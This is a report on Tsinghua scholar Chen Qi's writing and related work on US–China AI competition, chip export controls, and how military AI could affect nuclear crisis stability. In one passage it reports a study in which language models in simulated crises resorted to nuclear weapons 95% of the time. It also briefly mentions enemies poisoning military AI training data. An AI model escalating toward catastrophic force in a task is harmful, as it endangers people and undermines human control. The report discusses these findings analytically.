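# Chen Qi on US–China technology competition and AI governance

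## Who Chen Qi is and what he has written on AI

Chen Qi (陈琪) is a Chinese scholar of international relations. He is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a deputy director of its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank on foreign and security policy. He mainly studies relations between the United States and China. In 2020 and 2023 he also published work with co-authors on how artificial intelligence affects international security.

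The United States and China are the leading powers in AI, and they compete over it. Washington restricts the advanced chips that Chinese firms can buy, both militaries are building AI into their weapons and intelligence work, and governments argue about which military uses to rule out. Chen's work covers all of these subjects, but he has said much more about the rivalry than about AI. The most detailed text on AI published under his name is mostly a survey of other people's views, so readers looking for his own position need to check whose view each text is presenting.

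### Career and posts

Chen studied international politics at Peking University and then at Renmin University, and received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2002, according to his Tsinghua faculty profile, *Chen Qi*. He was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001 and at the University of Illinois in 2005.

His early research was on intervention by one state in the affairs of another, and what makes others accept it as legitimate. He published two articles on the subject in 2009, and in a 2012 book he studied it through the Spring and Autumn period (roughly 770 to 476 BC), when many rival states shared what is now China. Around 2015 he turned to international institutions, with papers on the role of leadership in their design and on global economic governance. The closest he came to technology was in two projects for China's Ministry of Science and Technology,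 one comparing how Chinese and American innovation institutes operate and the other on Nordic countries' innovation strategies. Tsinghua's list of his publications ends in 2017 and has no titles on AI.

Until June 2020 Chen was also a resident scholar at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a Beijing centre that Tsinghua University ran with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He ran the centre's US–China Track 2 dialogue, according to the Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Chen Qi*. Track 2 dialogues, which Fu Ying and John Allen (2020) call "unofficial" in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, are meetings between scholars and former officials of two countries, who do not negotiate for their governments. At one such meeting, held online in April 2025, experts convened by CISS and Carnegie discussed cooperation and competition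 in AI and the spread of the technology to developing countries (CISS, 2025).

Which of Chen's posts are current takes some sorting out, because the online profiles of him are of different ages. CISS had him on its staff list in December 2026 as deputy director and professor, alongside two other deputy directors, Liu Feng and Xiao Qian, and under the director, Da Wei. The faculty list of Tsinghua University also has him among the professors of international relations, with China–US relations, international organizations and global governance as his fields. Those two posts are safe. His directorship of Tsinghua's Center for US–China Relations is less so. It appears in CISS's *CHEN Qi* and in Tsinghua University's *CHEN Qi*, a profile on the website of the university's AI governance institute, but both profiles still include the Carnegie post that ended in 2020. His membership of an expert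 group of the United Nations Commission on Human Security is certainly over, since Carnegie dates it to 2006–2008. (The CISS profile has a UN "National Security Committee" instead, evidently a slip.)

### CISS and the Chinese state

CISS was founded on 7 November 2018. Its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) lists one of its two aims as following changes in world politics and offering policy suggestions to decision-makers. On Think Tanks' directory entry *Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University* gives the other as making China's ideas and policies better understood abroad. The centre has worked on AI from early on, and since 2019 it has held regular Track 2 talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

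Scholars at CISS publish under their own names and speak for themselves, and their writing does not commit the Chinese government. But the centre has ties to the state. It says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee heads its management committee. Chen's writing is therefore evidence of what a well-placed scholar thinks and can publish in China. When he agrees with official policy, the agreement alone does not show whether he is advising the government, explaining its policy or following it. The views of his CISS colleagues Da Wei and Xiao Qian are not necessarily his.

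### The terms of the debate

Chen and his co-authors use a small set of terms, some from trade policy and some from international relations theory.

*Export controls* are government rules that forbid or license the sale abroad of certain goods and technologies, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The standard example is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The first Trump administration put it on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that can be sold American technology only under licence. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Guancha's interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, presents that listing as an early step in a campaign that has intensified since. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a limited set of technologies, and introduced broad restrictions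 on semiconductors in 2022.

*Decoupling* is the partial or full separation of two countries' trade, supply chains and research. If a Chinese firm can no longer buy an American chip and switches to a Chinese one, the two economies have decoupled a little. American output of science and engineering publications would drop steeply if the United States cut its research ties with China, according to a publication count cited in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the survey paper Chen co-wrote. Decoupling can also happen without a formal ban. Universities in both countries already find it hard to keep up productive contacts without falling under suspicion, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*.

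That suspicion is a product of *securitization*, which means presenting an ordinary matter, such as trade in chips or a joint physics paper, as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Chen's colleague Xiao (2026) gives a recent example, a US House of Representatives committee report on how China acquires advanced AI, titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Xiao writes that such beliefs lead Washington to see the competition "less as a matter of innovation, and more as one of national security", but she leaves open whether they are fully substantiated. A policy can be securitized even if the threat is real, because the term describes how politicians have framed the policy.

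A *security dilemma* arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. Zhu and colleagues report the view that China and the United States are already caught in one over AI. On this view, Washington treats China's progress as a threat and tries to hold it back, and Beijing concludes that it must move faster to withstand the pressure, which gives Washington more reason for alarm.

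*Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. If two countries each keep some missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, those missiles would survive a surprise attack, so neither side gains much by attacking first. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), a Chinese article on how US military AI affects stability between the United States and China, distinguishes crisis stability, in which neither side feels pressed to strike first in a confrontation, from arms-race stability, in which neither feels compelled to keep building weapons. If better sensors began to find the submarines, both kinds of stability could fail, because a country might fire its missiles for fear of losing its submarines, and might build more submarines to make up for those it expects to lose.

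### Five texts of unequal weight

A search for Chen Qi will turn up several people with that name. This report covers the Tsinghua professor, who has written five texts related to US–China technology competition or AI.

The two oldest pieces are for Carnegie. "Competition and Cooperation in U.S.–China Relations", an English working paper of 9 January 2014, is on Tsinghua's list of his publications, and the other piece dates from 2018. They are useful for understanding his general outlook on the rivalry, but not his reaction to the 2022 chip restrictions or ChatGPT, which came later.

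In 2020 Chen and Zhu Rongsheng, a younger researcher at CISS, published a four-page Chinese article on why people worry about AI's impact on international security. It appeared in *People's Tribune* (人民论坛), a magazine that belongs to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Chen is listed first, which makes the article the best evidence of his own thinking about AI, although a senior professor may also be listed first because of rank. An English report with almost the same title, CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), came out that February and is probably a version of the same work, though CISS's web page for it names no author. The report starts from the premise that AI is still "weak", able to perform only a particular task or address a specific issue. That was a fair description in early 2020 but fits today's general-purpose models badly, so any fears Chen and Zhu had about military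 AI were about much more limited systems.

Chen gave an interview on his own to the *Global Times*, a daily that also belongs to the *People's Daily*. An English translation is on csloh, a personal Substack newsletter. The translation is undated, but the interview is very likely from 2023, because Chen refers to China's Global Civilization Initiative, which Beijing launched that March, and the interviewer mentions a "wave of reconciliation" in the Middle East. It is the best source for his view of the US–China contest because he speaks in his own voice, without co-authors, and makes recommendations. However, the English wording is the translator's, and the interviewer's loaded questions ("How should we break free from the US siege?") may have slanted his answers the same way. Chen discusses export controls, talent and "bottle-necks" in high technology, but not AI, algorithms or autonomous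 weapons, so the text that is most clearly his doesn't cover the subject AI researchers would consult him about.

The 2023 paper is entirely about AI, but Chen's contribution to it is hard to determine. It appeared in Chinese in the March 2023 issue of *China Science and Technology Forum* (中国科技论坛). Zhu Rongsheng is the first author, followed by Feng Ziwen of the City University of Macau, Chen Qi, and Chen Jin of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management. The journal received the manuscript in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

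The four authors say they aim to sort out the existing arguments about military AI and its governance, not to offer a theory of how norms arise. Much of the paper therefore reports views with phrases such as "one view holds" or "some researchers believe". Such phrases show only that the four thought a position worth reporting. Elsewhere they make claims of their own, for instance that no single approach to governing military AI will dominate in the short term. All four share such claims, and a third author may have drafted them, edited them or merely agreed to them.

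The 2023 paper appears to have been mainly Zhu's project. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu 2021), a CISS report on military AI and US–China cooperation, starts from the same study of six countries' military AI programmes that opens the 2023 paper's main argument. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su 2023), a report on trends in AI security governance, acknowledges the same research grant as the 2023 paper. Chen is not an author of either report. The 2023 paper cites his 2020 article with Zhu only once, on how a state might protect its nuclear forces from an enemy that uses AI to find them. It is therefore fair to cite the 2023 paper as the work of Zhu and colleagues, including Chen. An interview in which Chen stated a view outright would be stronger evidence of his position than a joint paper, but no such interview on AI has come to light.

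Web searches in Chinese turned up no text by Chen from 2024, 2025 or 2026, though he may have given talks or newspaper interviews that such searches miss. CISS worked on AI throughout those years, but other people are named on the work. Its June 2026 report on AI in the two countries, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has five authors, not including Chen. Da Wei co-chaired the April 2025 dialogue with Carnegie, the institution for which Chen had once run such talks, and CISS (2025) lists Da as co-chair of the next one that October. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed to open government talks on AI (Xiao and colleagues, 2026, introduction). Zhu, Chen and their co-authors had called for talks of that kind three years earlier, but the searches found no comment by Chen on the agreement.

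## How Chen sees the contest over technology

In the *Global Times* interview, Chen treats technology as one part of a larger struggle between China and the United States, and he expects the next few years to settle most of it. He doesn't mention AI chips in the interview, and a news search found no comment from him elsewhere on AI export controls, so applying his view to chips takes some inference.

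### The next five to ten years

In the translation on csloh, Chen says that the next five to ten years will determine the "basic outcome" of the competition. If the interview dates from 2023, that period ends between 2028 and 2033. The Chinese original, which would settle the date, has not been found.

Chen gives little reason for this time frame beyond saying that both governments' official policy statements make its importance obvious. He doesn't tie it to any technical milestone. He also doesn't expect an overall winner. He thinks the result will depend mainly on which country keeps its system vigorous and makes fewer blunders, and that a country that stops reforming its policies and institutions will fall behind.

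Chen expects Washington to build alliances around China and to use export controls and military deterrence to slow the modernisation of the Chinese armed forces, particularly over Taiwan. He expects it to try to "de-Sinicize" supply chains, or cut China out of them, through stricter export controls and "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of American law to companies in other countries. He also expects it to present the rivalry to the world as a defence of Western values. He thinks the military measures are meant to preserve American hegemony and the economic ones to slow China's growth. He does not consider whether Washington might have a security reason for some controls even if it did not want to hold China back.

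Chen calls the competition for talent the most important element of the US–China rivalry. American universities still draw young people from many countries, while China has to overcome institutional hurdles and a brain drain despite the rise of its own universities. Chen wants China to break free of foreign "bottle-necks" in high technology, so that the United States "cannot and dare not 'decouple'". He also wants China to stay open to the outside world.

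Chen doesn't spell out how self-reliance and openness would together prevent decoupling, but the reasoning seems to be that they would give the United States less reason to seek it. If Chinese firms could make their own advanced chips while American firms still depended on Chinese parts and customers, a break would do the United States considerable harm and would no longer cripple China. The weakness in this reasoning is that American officials can foresee losing their leverage, which gives them a reason to use it early. China's push to end the bottlenecks may therefore bring on the restrictions it is meant to deter.

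### What changed after 2014 and 2018

Chen (2014), in *Competition and Cooperation in U.S.-China Relations*, described a rivalry that played out mostly at sea. He accused the United States of abusing freedom of navigation to gather intelligence on the Chinese military, citing a 2009 standoff between the US Navy ship *Impeccable* and five Chinese vessels. He also recommended that the two countries build trust by working together on climate change and nonproliferation, but he did not discuss technology.

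By April 2018 the dispute had moved to trade. In *Cooperation Is the Best Way to Build a Bright Future for All*, a column for the state newspaper *China Daily* that Carnegie reposted, Chen (2018) wrote that the two countries might strike a new balance, in which China would import more and lower its tariffs, and the United States would ease its restrictions on high-tech exports. He added that China would face more severe challenges afterwards.

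In 2018, Chen therefore regarded high-tech export restrictions as something the two governments could bargain over. In the interview he regards them as a tool of containment and proposes no bargain or joint work with Washington. The broad American chip restrictions of 2022 came between the two texts and probably explain part of the change. The newspaper's loaded questions may explain some of it too. In all three texts he puts most of the blame for the tension on Washington, and economic openness is part of his answer both in 2018 and in the interview.

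Washington has since licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, but it has not opened chip controls to general negotiation. When the two governments held trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said controls on advanced AI chips were not on the agenda, according to *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰卫视).

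### Values and interdependence in the 2023 paper

In one short passage of their survey, Zhu and colleagues, including Chen, present two opposing views of the competition for technological leadership.

They report a view from policy circles that the competition is moving towards a "tragedy of great power politics", because AI will shift the economic and military balance between states. They cite American statements from 2021 as evidence. In March the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for a strategy to compete with China. In July the secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser said at a commission event that the United States must keep its lead and work with allies to uphold democratic values and write the rules.

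The authors themselves then argue that zero-sum thinking of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, will push the world towards division and fierce confrontation. They cite a 2019 warning from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, about two separate worlds, each with its own currency, internet and AI capabilities.

Chen says something close to this in the interview, where he predicts that Washington will make the conflict ideological and advises China not to waste its resources on arguments about values. The warning is therefore one of the few claims in the joint paper that readers can connect to him with some confidence. But the argument still needs evidence that talk of values makes the division worse, because two governments could divide the world's technology just as thoroughly by cutting each other off from chips for purely military reasons.

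The opposing view, which they take from other Chinese scholars, is that the two countries should recognise how much they depend on each other and pay attention to absolute gains, meaning what each gains regardless of whether the other gains more. The four themselves add that China and the United States already form an inseparable community in developing AI, and that cutting research ties would hurt both.

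They support the second claim with a study by Lee and Haupt, who used Scopus, a large database of academic publications, to examine five years of papers that American and Chinese researchers wrote together. Without these joint papers, American output would have declined, while China's would still have grown. Research Money's *Sharp focus on U.S.-China research collaborations has implications for Canada* adds figures on who led and paid for the work. Some 49% of first authors were affiliated with China. Seven of the top ten funders were Chinese, and Chinese funders supported about 3.5 times as many of the papers as American funders.

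These numbers are good evidence that Chinese scientists were full partners in the research, but weaker evidence that a break would be equally bad for both countries, since by this measure the United States had more to lose. The comparison also assumes that the scientists who wrote the joint papers would have written nothing else in their place. It covers science and engineering as a whole, before the 2022 chip restrictions, so we can't learn much from it about AI in particular. A supporter of controls could accept every figure and still think that keeping a military advantage is worth losing some papers.

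### The American case for controls

Chen does not use the term "securitization" in the interview or in either Carnegie piece, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University does in *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Cai describes the first Trump administration as having securitized technological competition, mostly by restricting individual companies and deals. The Biden administration targeted the whole process of building advanced AI, and in 2024 it extended its chip restrictions to high-bandwidth memory. Cai describes how American policy grew, but judging Chen's view fairly also requires considering the reasons the policy's supporters give.

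The military reason is that advanced chips have both civilian and military uses. A data centre that trains a commercial chatbot can also train a system that analyses satellite images or searches for flaws in an enemy's software, and an American official who approves a sale cannot reliably find out which it will do. Advanced chips are also hard to make, so restricting them is one of the few ways a government can slow a rival's military AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), describes the aim in general terms as keeping others from exploiting sensitive technology "in ways that threaten U.S. national security".

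A second argument concerns the American lead in computing power, or compute. The research firm Rhodium Group set out the reasoning in its analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. AI developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. Models cannot yet do this without human help, but they may be able to soon, and a lead of a few months could then become decisive. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and many supporters of tough controls conclude that the United States has only a limited time to use its advantage. On safety, they also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development of dangerous systems only if China slows down as well.

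Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues the reverse. He sees AI that improves AI as just another step in normal development, and thinks tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Cai expects that if Washington cracks down harder on Chinese models, the competition will shift towards open-source models that anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues doubt that any lead would last, because AI has both civilian and military uses and spreads easily. They are also unsure how much military advantage AI will bring.

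Rhodium Group estimated what the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms would be. In its transactional scenario, Chinese firms may rent American compute through large US cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces its controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
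|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese output, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But Huang argues that strict controls would cause Chinese output to grow strongly. If that is right, the proper comparison is between strict controls with strong Chinese output and a transactional policy with weak Chinese output, and the gap in 2030 is five times in both cases. The controls would widen the lead for only a few years. That may be enough to justify them for someone who expects AI to start building its own successors before 2030, but probably not for someone who expects gradual progress.

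### Controls on both sides in late 2026

American policy has been less steady than Chen expected. He described Washington as too polarised and too rigid about China to change course. But it licensed H200 sales while leaving open a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American compute in data centres abroad, then closed the loophole in November 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that since 19 November data centres have needed a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Washington fears that buyers will pass them on, although qualifying companies with American headquarters are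 exempt. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, to the Entity List.

The rule closely fits Chen's prediction of more "long-arm jurisdiction", since it covers data centres outside both countries. It is a weaker fit for the concern in the joint paper about a contest of values, because the five countries are listed for the risk of diversion and some of them, such as Brazil, are democracies. Rhodium Group expects American policy to stay muddled, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation, which gives some support to Chen's idea that Washington might not "dare" to decouple.

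China is preparing its own controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, the restrictions would cover a large model if its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten best. The draft would ban outright the export of models trained on China's "core data".

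Chen links the draft to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Without controls, a company could develop technology in China, move abroad and sell it to an American buyer. The new list would make clear in advance which technologies Beijing will not allow to leave the country.

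The draft would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, and it would not control technology that is already public. In the commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, says that Washington sorts buyers by country and political camp, while Beijing uses objective technical criteria. This contrast is only partly right, because 玉渊谭天 also reports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier access to Chinese technology for their joint projects, which is itself a distinction between countries.

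The draft makes Chen's account of export controls look one-sided. In the interview, he describes them as something Washington does to China to stay on top. Beijing now proposes to use them too, citing national security, so their use alone cannot prove that a government is seeking hegemony. His advice that China stay open is harder to test until the ministries settle the final list. The exemptions are consistent with that advice, but a Chinese company that keeps a large model private, as Baidu does with ERNIE 5.0, would need permission to transfer the underlying technology abroad.

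## How rivalry makes military AI more dangerous

Export controls give Beijing a reason to develop its own AI faster, and China's progress gives Washington a reason to do the same. Zhu and colleagues, including Chen, describe how this rush could make weapons less reliable and nuclear crises harder to control. They take most of the steps in this argument from other researchers.

### The arms race

Governments can roughly count a rival's bombers and missile silos, but they can't measure its military AI in the same way. AI has both civilian and military uses, and developers can train military systems partly with tools that anyone can obtain. Neither side can therefore tell how much military advantage the other is getting from AI, or what it intends to do with it. Zhu and colleagues argue that this uncertainty magnifies each state's fear for its survival. The technology also improves quickly,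 so even a modest lead can look threatening.

China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" helps AI advances pass quickly from private companies to the armed forces, as *China's Military Employment of Artificial Intelligence and Its Security Implications* explains. An American analyst therefore can't safely dismiss a Chinese company's research as merely commercial. A Chinese analyst has the same problem with American companies, because the Pentagon depends on private companies for AI more than it did for earlier weapons.

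If neither side can judge the other, each has reason to assume the worst and speed up. Zhu and colleagues take their account of the US–China security dilemma from a 2019 article by Li Zheng, written three years before the broad chip restrictions gave Beijing a much more concrete reason to hurry. Zhu and colleagues add that Washington could win the technological lead and become less secure as a result.

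Speed is dangerous because many AI systems are easy to attack or fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Zhu and colleagues report that governments under pressure may loosen their safety limits and even accept substandard or untested weapons, although these weaknesses ought to make commanders cautious and slow the race. They cite the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger for each country is that it will rush unsafe systems into use because it believes it is in a race, not that it will fall behind.

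This step matters most to the argument but has the least evidence. Scharre warned about what could happen, and Zhu and colleagues name no weapon that skipped its tests because of US–China competition. They discuss the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's ground attack stalled and it gained the upper hand with drones, including the TB2 and the Harop. Some analysts expected other countries to buy armed drones as a result. The war illustrates how success on the battlefield creates demand, but it is weak evidence of whether countries will cut corners on AI, because operators fly the TB2 remotely.

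Spending figures don't settle the question either. Zhu (2021) reported that the Pentagon's investment in AI grew from about $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in 2020, spread over more than 600 projects. The growth was fast, but the total was still well under 1% of the American defence budget, and a government can spend more on AI without testing it less.

### Pressure to strike first

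The nuclear part of the argument is about crisis stability. Suppose a country keeps 100 nuclear missiles on moving trucks, one per truck. If its enemy can find 40 of them at any given moment, 60 missiles would survive a surprise attack. That is enough for a devastating reply, so the enemy has little reason to attack and the country does not need to rush to launch.

Now suppose the enemy uses AI to search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and can find 95 of the trucks. Only five missiles would survive an attack, and missile defences might stop those. In a crisis, the country's leaders would have to choose between firing early and risking the loss of nearly all their missiles. The enemy's leaders would know this and would have a reason to attack before the missiles left the ground. The country's leaders would face the same choice if the search worked less well than this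 but they believed it worked this well.

Zhu and colleagues take the claim about detection from a study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND published the study in April 2018, though Zhu and colleagues date it to May 2017 in their text and 2018 in their reference list. Geist and Lohn drew on workshops with experts on nuclear weapons and AI, so their study contains informed judgements about what might happen, not measurements of how well any system finds missiles.

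Zhu and colleagues cite Chen's 2020 article for what the threatened country could do besides shooting first: attack the enemy's sensors, use adversarial AI to fool them, or deceive the enemy in other ways. They add that such measures may protect the missiles but make the country's behaviour harder to predict. Decoy trucks would probably do little harm, but if one of the enemy's satellites stopped working during a crisis, the enemy could not tell whether the country was hiding its missiles or about to launch them.

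Chinese strategists have a similar worry about cyberattacks. According to a policy brief by Jiang (2026), they believe that when it is hard to tell who is behind an attack, the uncertainty can lead to miscalculation and escalation in a crisis. Jiang adds that satellite internet such as Starlink has blurred the line between space security and cybersecurity. An attack on a sensor or communications link that was meant to prevent a war could therefore start one.

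Ding and Jiang apply the argument to China and the United States. Because China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, they worry less that China will strike out of fear than that the United States will be tempted to strike. AI could help the United States find Chinese launch sites and missile submarines, improve its own strike weapons, and intercept any missiles China fired back. American leaders might then expect to gain from striking first. The two dangers reinforce each other, since a country that sees its enemy tempted to strike has more reason to be afraid.

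The evidence on how well AI can find hidden missiles remains weak. Ding and Jiang cite a team at the University of Missouri that trained an algorithm to spot suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. Zhu and colleagues take the other side of the argument and cite what appears to be the same research, but as evidence about missile silos. Finding an air-defence site in a stored photograph is much easier than tracking a truck or a submarine whose crew is trying to hide it.

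### Bad data and misplaced trust

AI could also make a crisis worse by misleading the people who rely on it. Zhu and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The people who choose the algorithms and training data may unintentionally build in their biases. An enemy may poison the data, so that a system reports false intelligence and leads its own side into a trap. Even good advice can cause trouble if it leads to a move so unusual that the other side can't tell what it means. And leaders who believe the AI always works may show off their forces more recklessly.

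Ding and Jiang explain why keeping a human in charge may not solve this. American policy requires a person to confirm any use of nuclear weapons, but that person may have very little time to decide. A team at Carnegie Mellon University used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut one decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Operators also tend to accept a system's output without checking it, and to assume the safeguards on an old system still apply to its replacement. In Gaza, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected targets, said they did little more than approve its choices.

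Lavender is better evidence than most in this debate because it concerns real operators in a real war. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would probably examine the evidence much more closely than an officer who approves hundreds of targets and can easily fall into a routine. But the president might have only minutes, and Ding and Jiang point out that training data for nuclear decisions is very limited. They also fear that American developers will build an assumption of Chinese hostility into their systems, which would make aggressive recommendations more likely.

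### Reasons to expect less danger

Zhu and colleagues also present the views of researchers who think AI could strengthen deterrence. Nuclear powers often misjudge each other because they have poor information. If better reconnaissance let a government see that its rival's missiles were staying in their bases, the government would have less reason to panic and could trust the rival's promises more. A country that knew its silos were easy to find could also reinforce them.

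The same reconnaissance supports both conclusions. A satellite network that reassures one government may convince the other that it can no longer hide its missiles, and reinforced concrete doesn't protect missiles carried on trucks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many weapons each side has and how well it can hide them, and a country with a small arsenal is more vulnerable.

Some Chinese scholars rejected the nuclear argument early on. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes warfare, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) described the AI of the time as a tool that processes data by clear rules. They expected it to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and leave nuclear stability intact.

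Others whom Zhu and colleagues cite doubt that armed forces will adopt AI quickly enough for any of this to matter soon. They give figures for the United States from a 2019 interim report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Submitting the application | 2 weeks |
| Sharing the data needed for approval | 6 months |
| Getting other departments to let the software run on their platform | 6 months to 1 year |
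| Waiting for the software update | a few months |

Together the stages take more than a year. Zhu and colleagues attribute the delay to a peacetime mentality and an organisational culture of minimising risk. Members of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, also said military organisations resisted the technology because it would disrupt them before it brought any benefit.

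This reply seems to contradict the claim that rivalry loosens safety checks. Both could be right if governments follow slow procedures in peacetime and drop them when they feel threatened. The procedures would then give the least protection in a crisis, when an unreliable system could do the most harm. The figures are also seven years old, and they describe how long approval took, not how thorough it was.

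Zhu and colleagues don't take either side. They say the two sides are unlikely to compromise because most people on both argue from security theory and do little empirical research. They also think slow deployment weakens the case that AI is upsetting strategic stability. In their view, AI is an enabling technology that must be combined with networks, robots or missiles before it can transform war, and nobody yet knows whether or when it will.

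### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More evidence has appeared since then, though it doesn't fill the gap. In a King's College London study widely reported in February 2026, large language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts the finding but warns that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

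The 95% figure is a good reason not to let a language model make the decision. It is weaker support for Zhu and colleagues, who worry about human leaders trusting a machine too much. To test that, researchers would have to give people AI advice in a simulated crisis, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often they followed it.

Xiao Qian of CISS writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the English edition of the centre's June report, that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. For example, a drone that strays across a border because of a software fault could look like a provocation. Rivalry makes this more dangerous because a government that already expects hostility is less likely to believe it was an accident. Xiao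 doesn't cite an actual incident.

Ding and Jiang warn that American military AI could set off an arms race, but they also recommend that China improve its chips, algorithms and AI-assisted weapons to counter the American systems. They see this as defensive, and American planners could say the same about their own programmes. Their evidence that the arms race has already started is less convincing. They present China's DF-41 and DF-17 missiles as part of its response to American threats, but Chinese media had reported on both by 2019, before most of the American AI upgrades they list.

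Other Chinese scholars have questioned the framework. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the "trap" of comparing AI with nuclear technology, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that the comparison hides real differences in how the two technologies work, and that treating China and the United States as a new Cold War pair leaves out everyone else. The second criticism applies to Zhu and colleagues more than the first, since they distinguish AI from nuclear weapons but build their main example around the two powers. Qi Haotian, in an article for China-US Focus, also rejects the idea that AI is merely a "catalyst for conflict" between the two militaries. In July 2026, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, published by Chen's own centre, CISS, still treated whether AI would strengthen or erode strategic stability as an open question.

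### Uneven scrutiny of the two militaries

Zhu and colleagues are much more critical of American programmes than of Chinese ones. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and an advisory board called for strict testing of AI in high-risk weapons. Zhu and colleagues doubt such statements, objecting that the US Air Force has put AI on the F-35 fighter and the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber to improve targeting and coordination with drones.

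The objection is partly fair. A promise about who decides to launch doesn't cover how well a bomber can find its targets, and China has reason to care about both. But an AI targeting system on a B-2 doesn't break Shanahan's promise, because a human can still give the order.

They don't apply the same test to any Chinese aircraft, missile or submarine, though material was available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 58 journal articles on AI and future weapons that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. The omission may reflect what scholars can comfortably publish in a Chinese journal more than what the four believe, but Chen's other writing doesn't correct it. In *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, a short commentary, Zhu and Chen (2022) call China a "responsible power" and point to its part in international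 agreements on AI ethics.

The imbalance matters because the argument about crisis stability also applies to the United States. Ding and Jiang report that China has made breakthroughs in anti-submarine warfare, and cite Chinese research on detecting submarines with a device small enough to fit on a drone. American missile submarines are the part of the US arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack. If China learned to find them, Washington would face the same pressure to strike first that Zhu and colleagues fear for countries that depend on retaliation.

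## What room rivalry leaves for common rules

If AI could push either country towards striking first in a crisis, both have a reason to agree on limits. Zhu and colleagues, including Chen, spend the second half of their 2023 paper on how states might come to share a norm for military AI. They describe three routes: arms control between governments, a treaty ban sought by campaigners, and restraint by the people who build the technology. Most of the proposals come from other researchers, but the judgements about what blocks each route are largely the four authors' own.

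### Arms control between great powers

The simplest kind of arms control is for one country to hold back by itself. Greg Allen, an American policy researcher, recommended this to the United States and pointed to 1969, when Washington gave up offensive biological weapons. It could do so because its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Allen reasoned that it likewise had no need to develop AI that might endanger the American homeland. The comparison is shaky because AI improves the missiles, drones and intelligence that a country would fall back on. Giving it up would therefore be a much greater sacrifice than giving up anthrax, which leaves a country's missiles intact.

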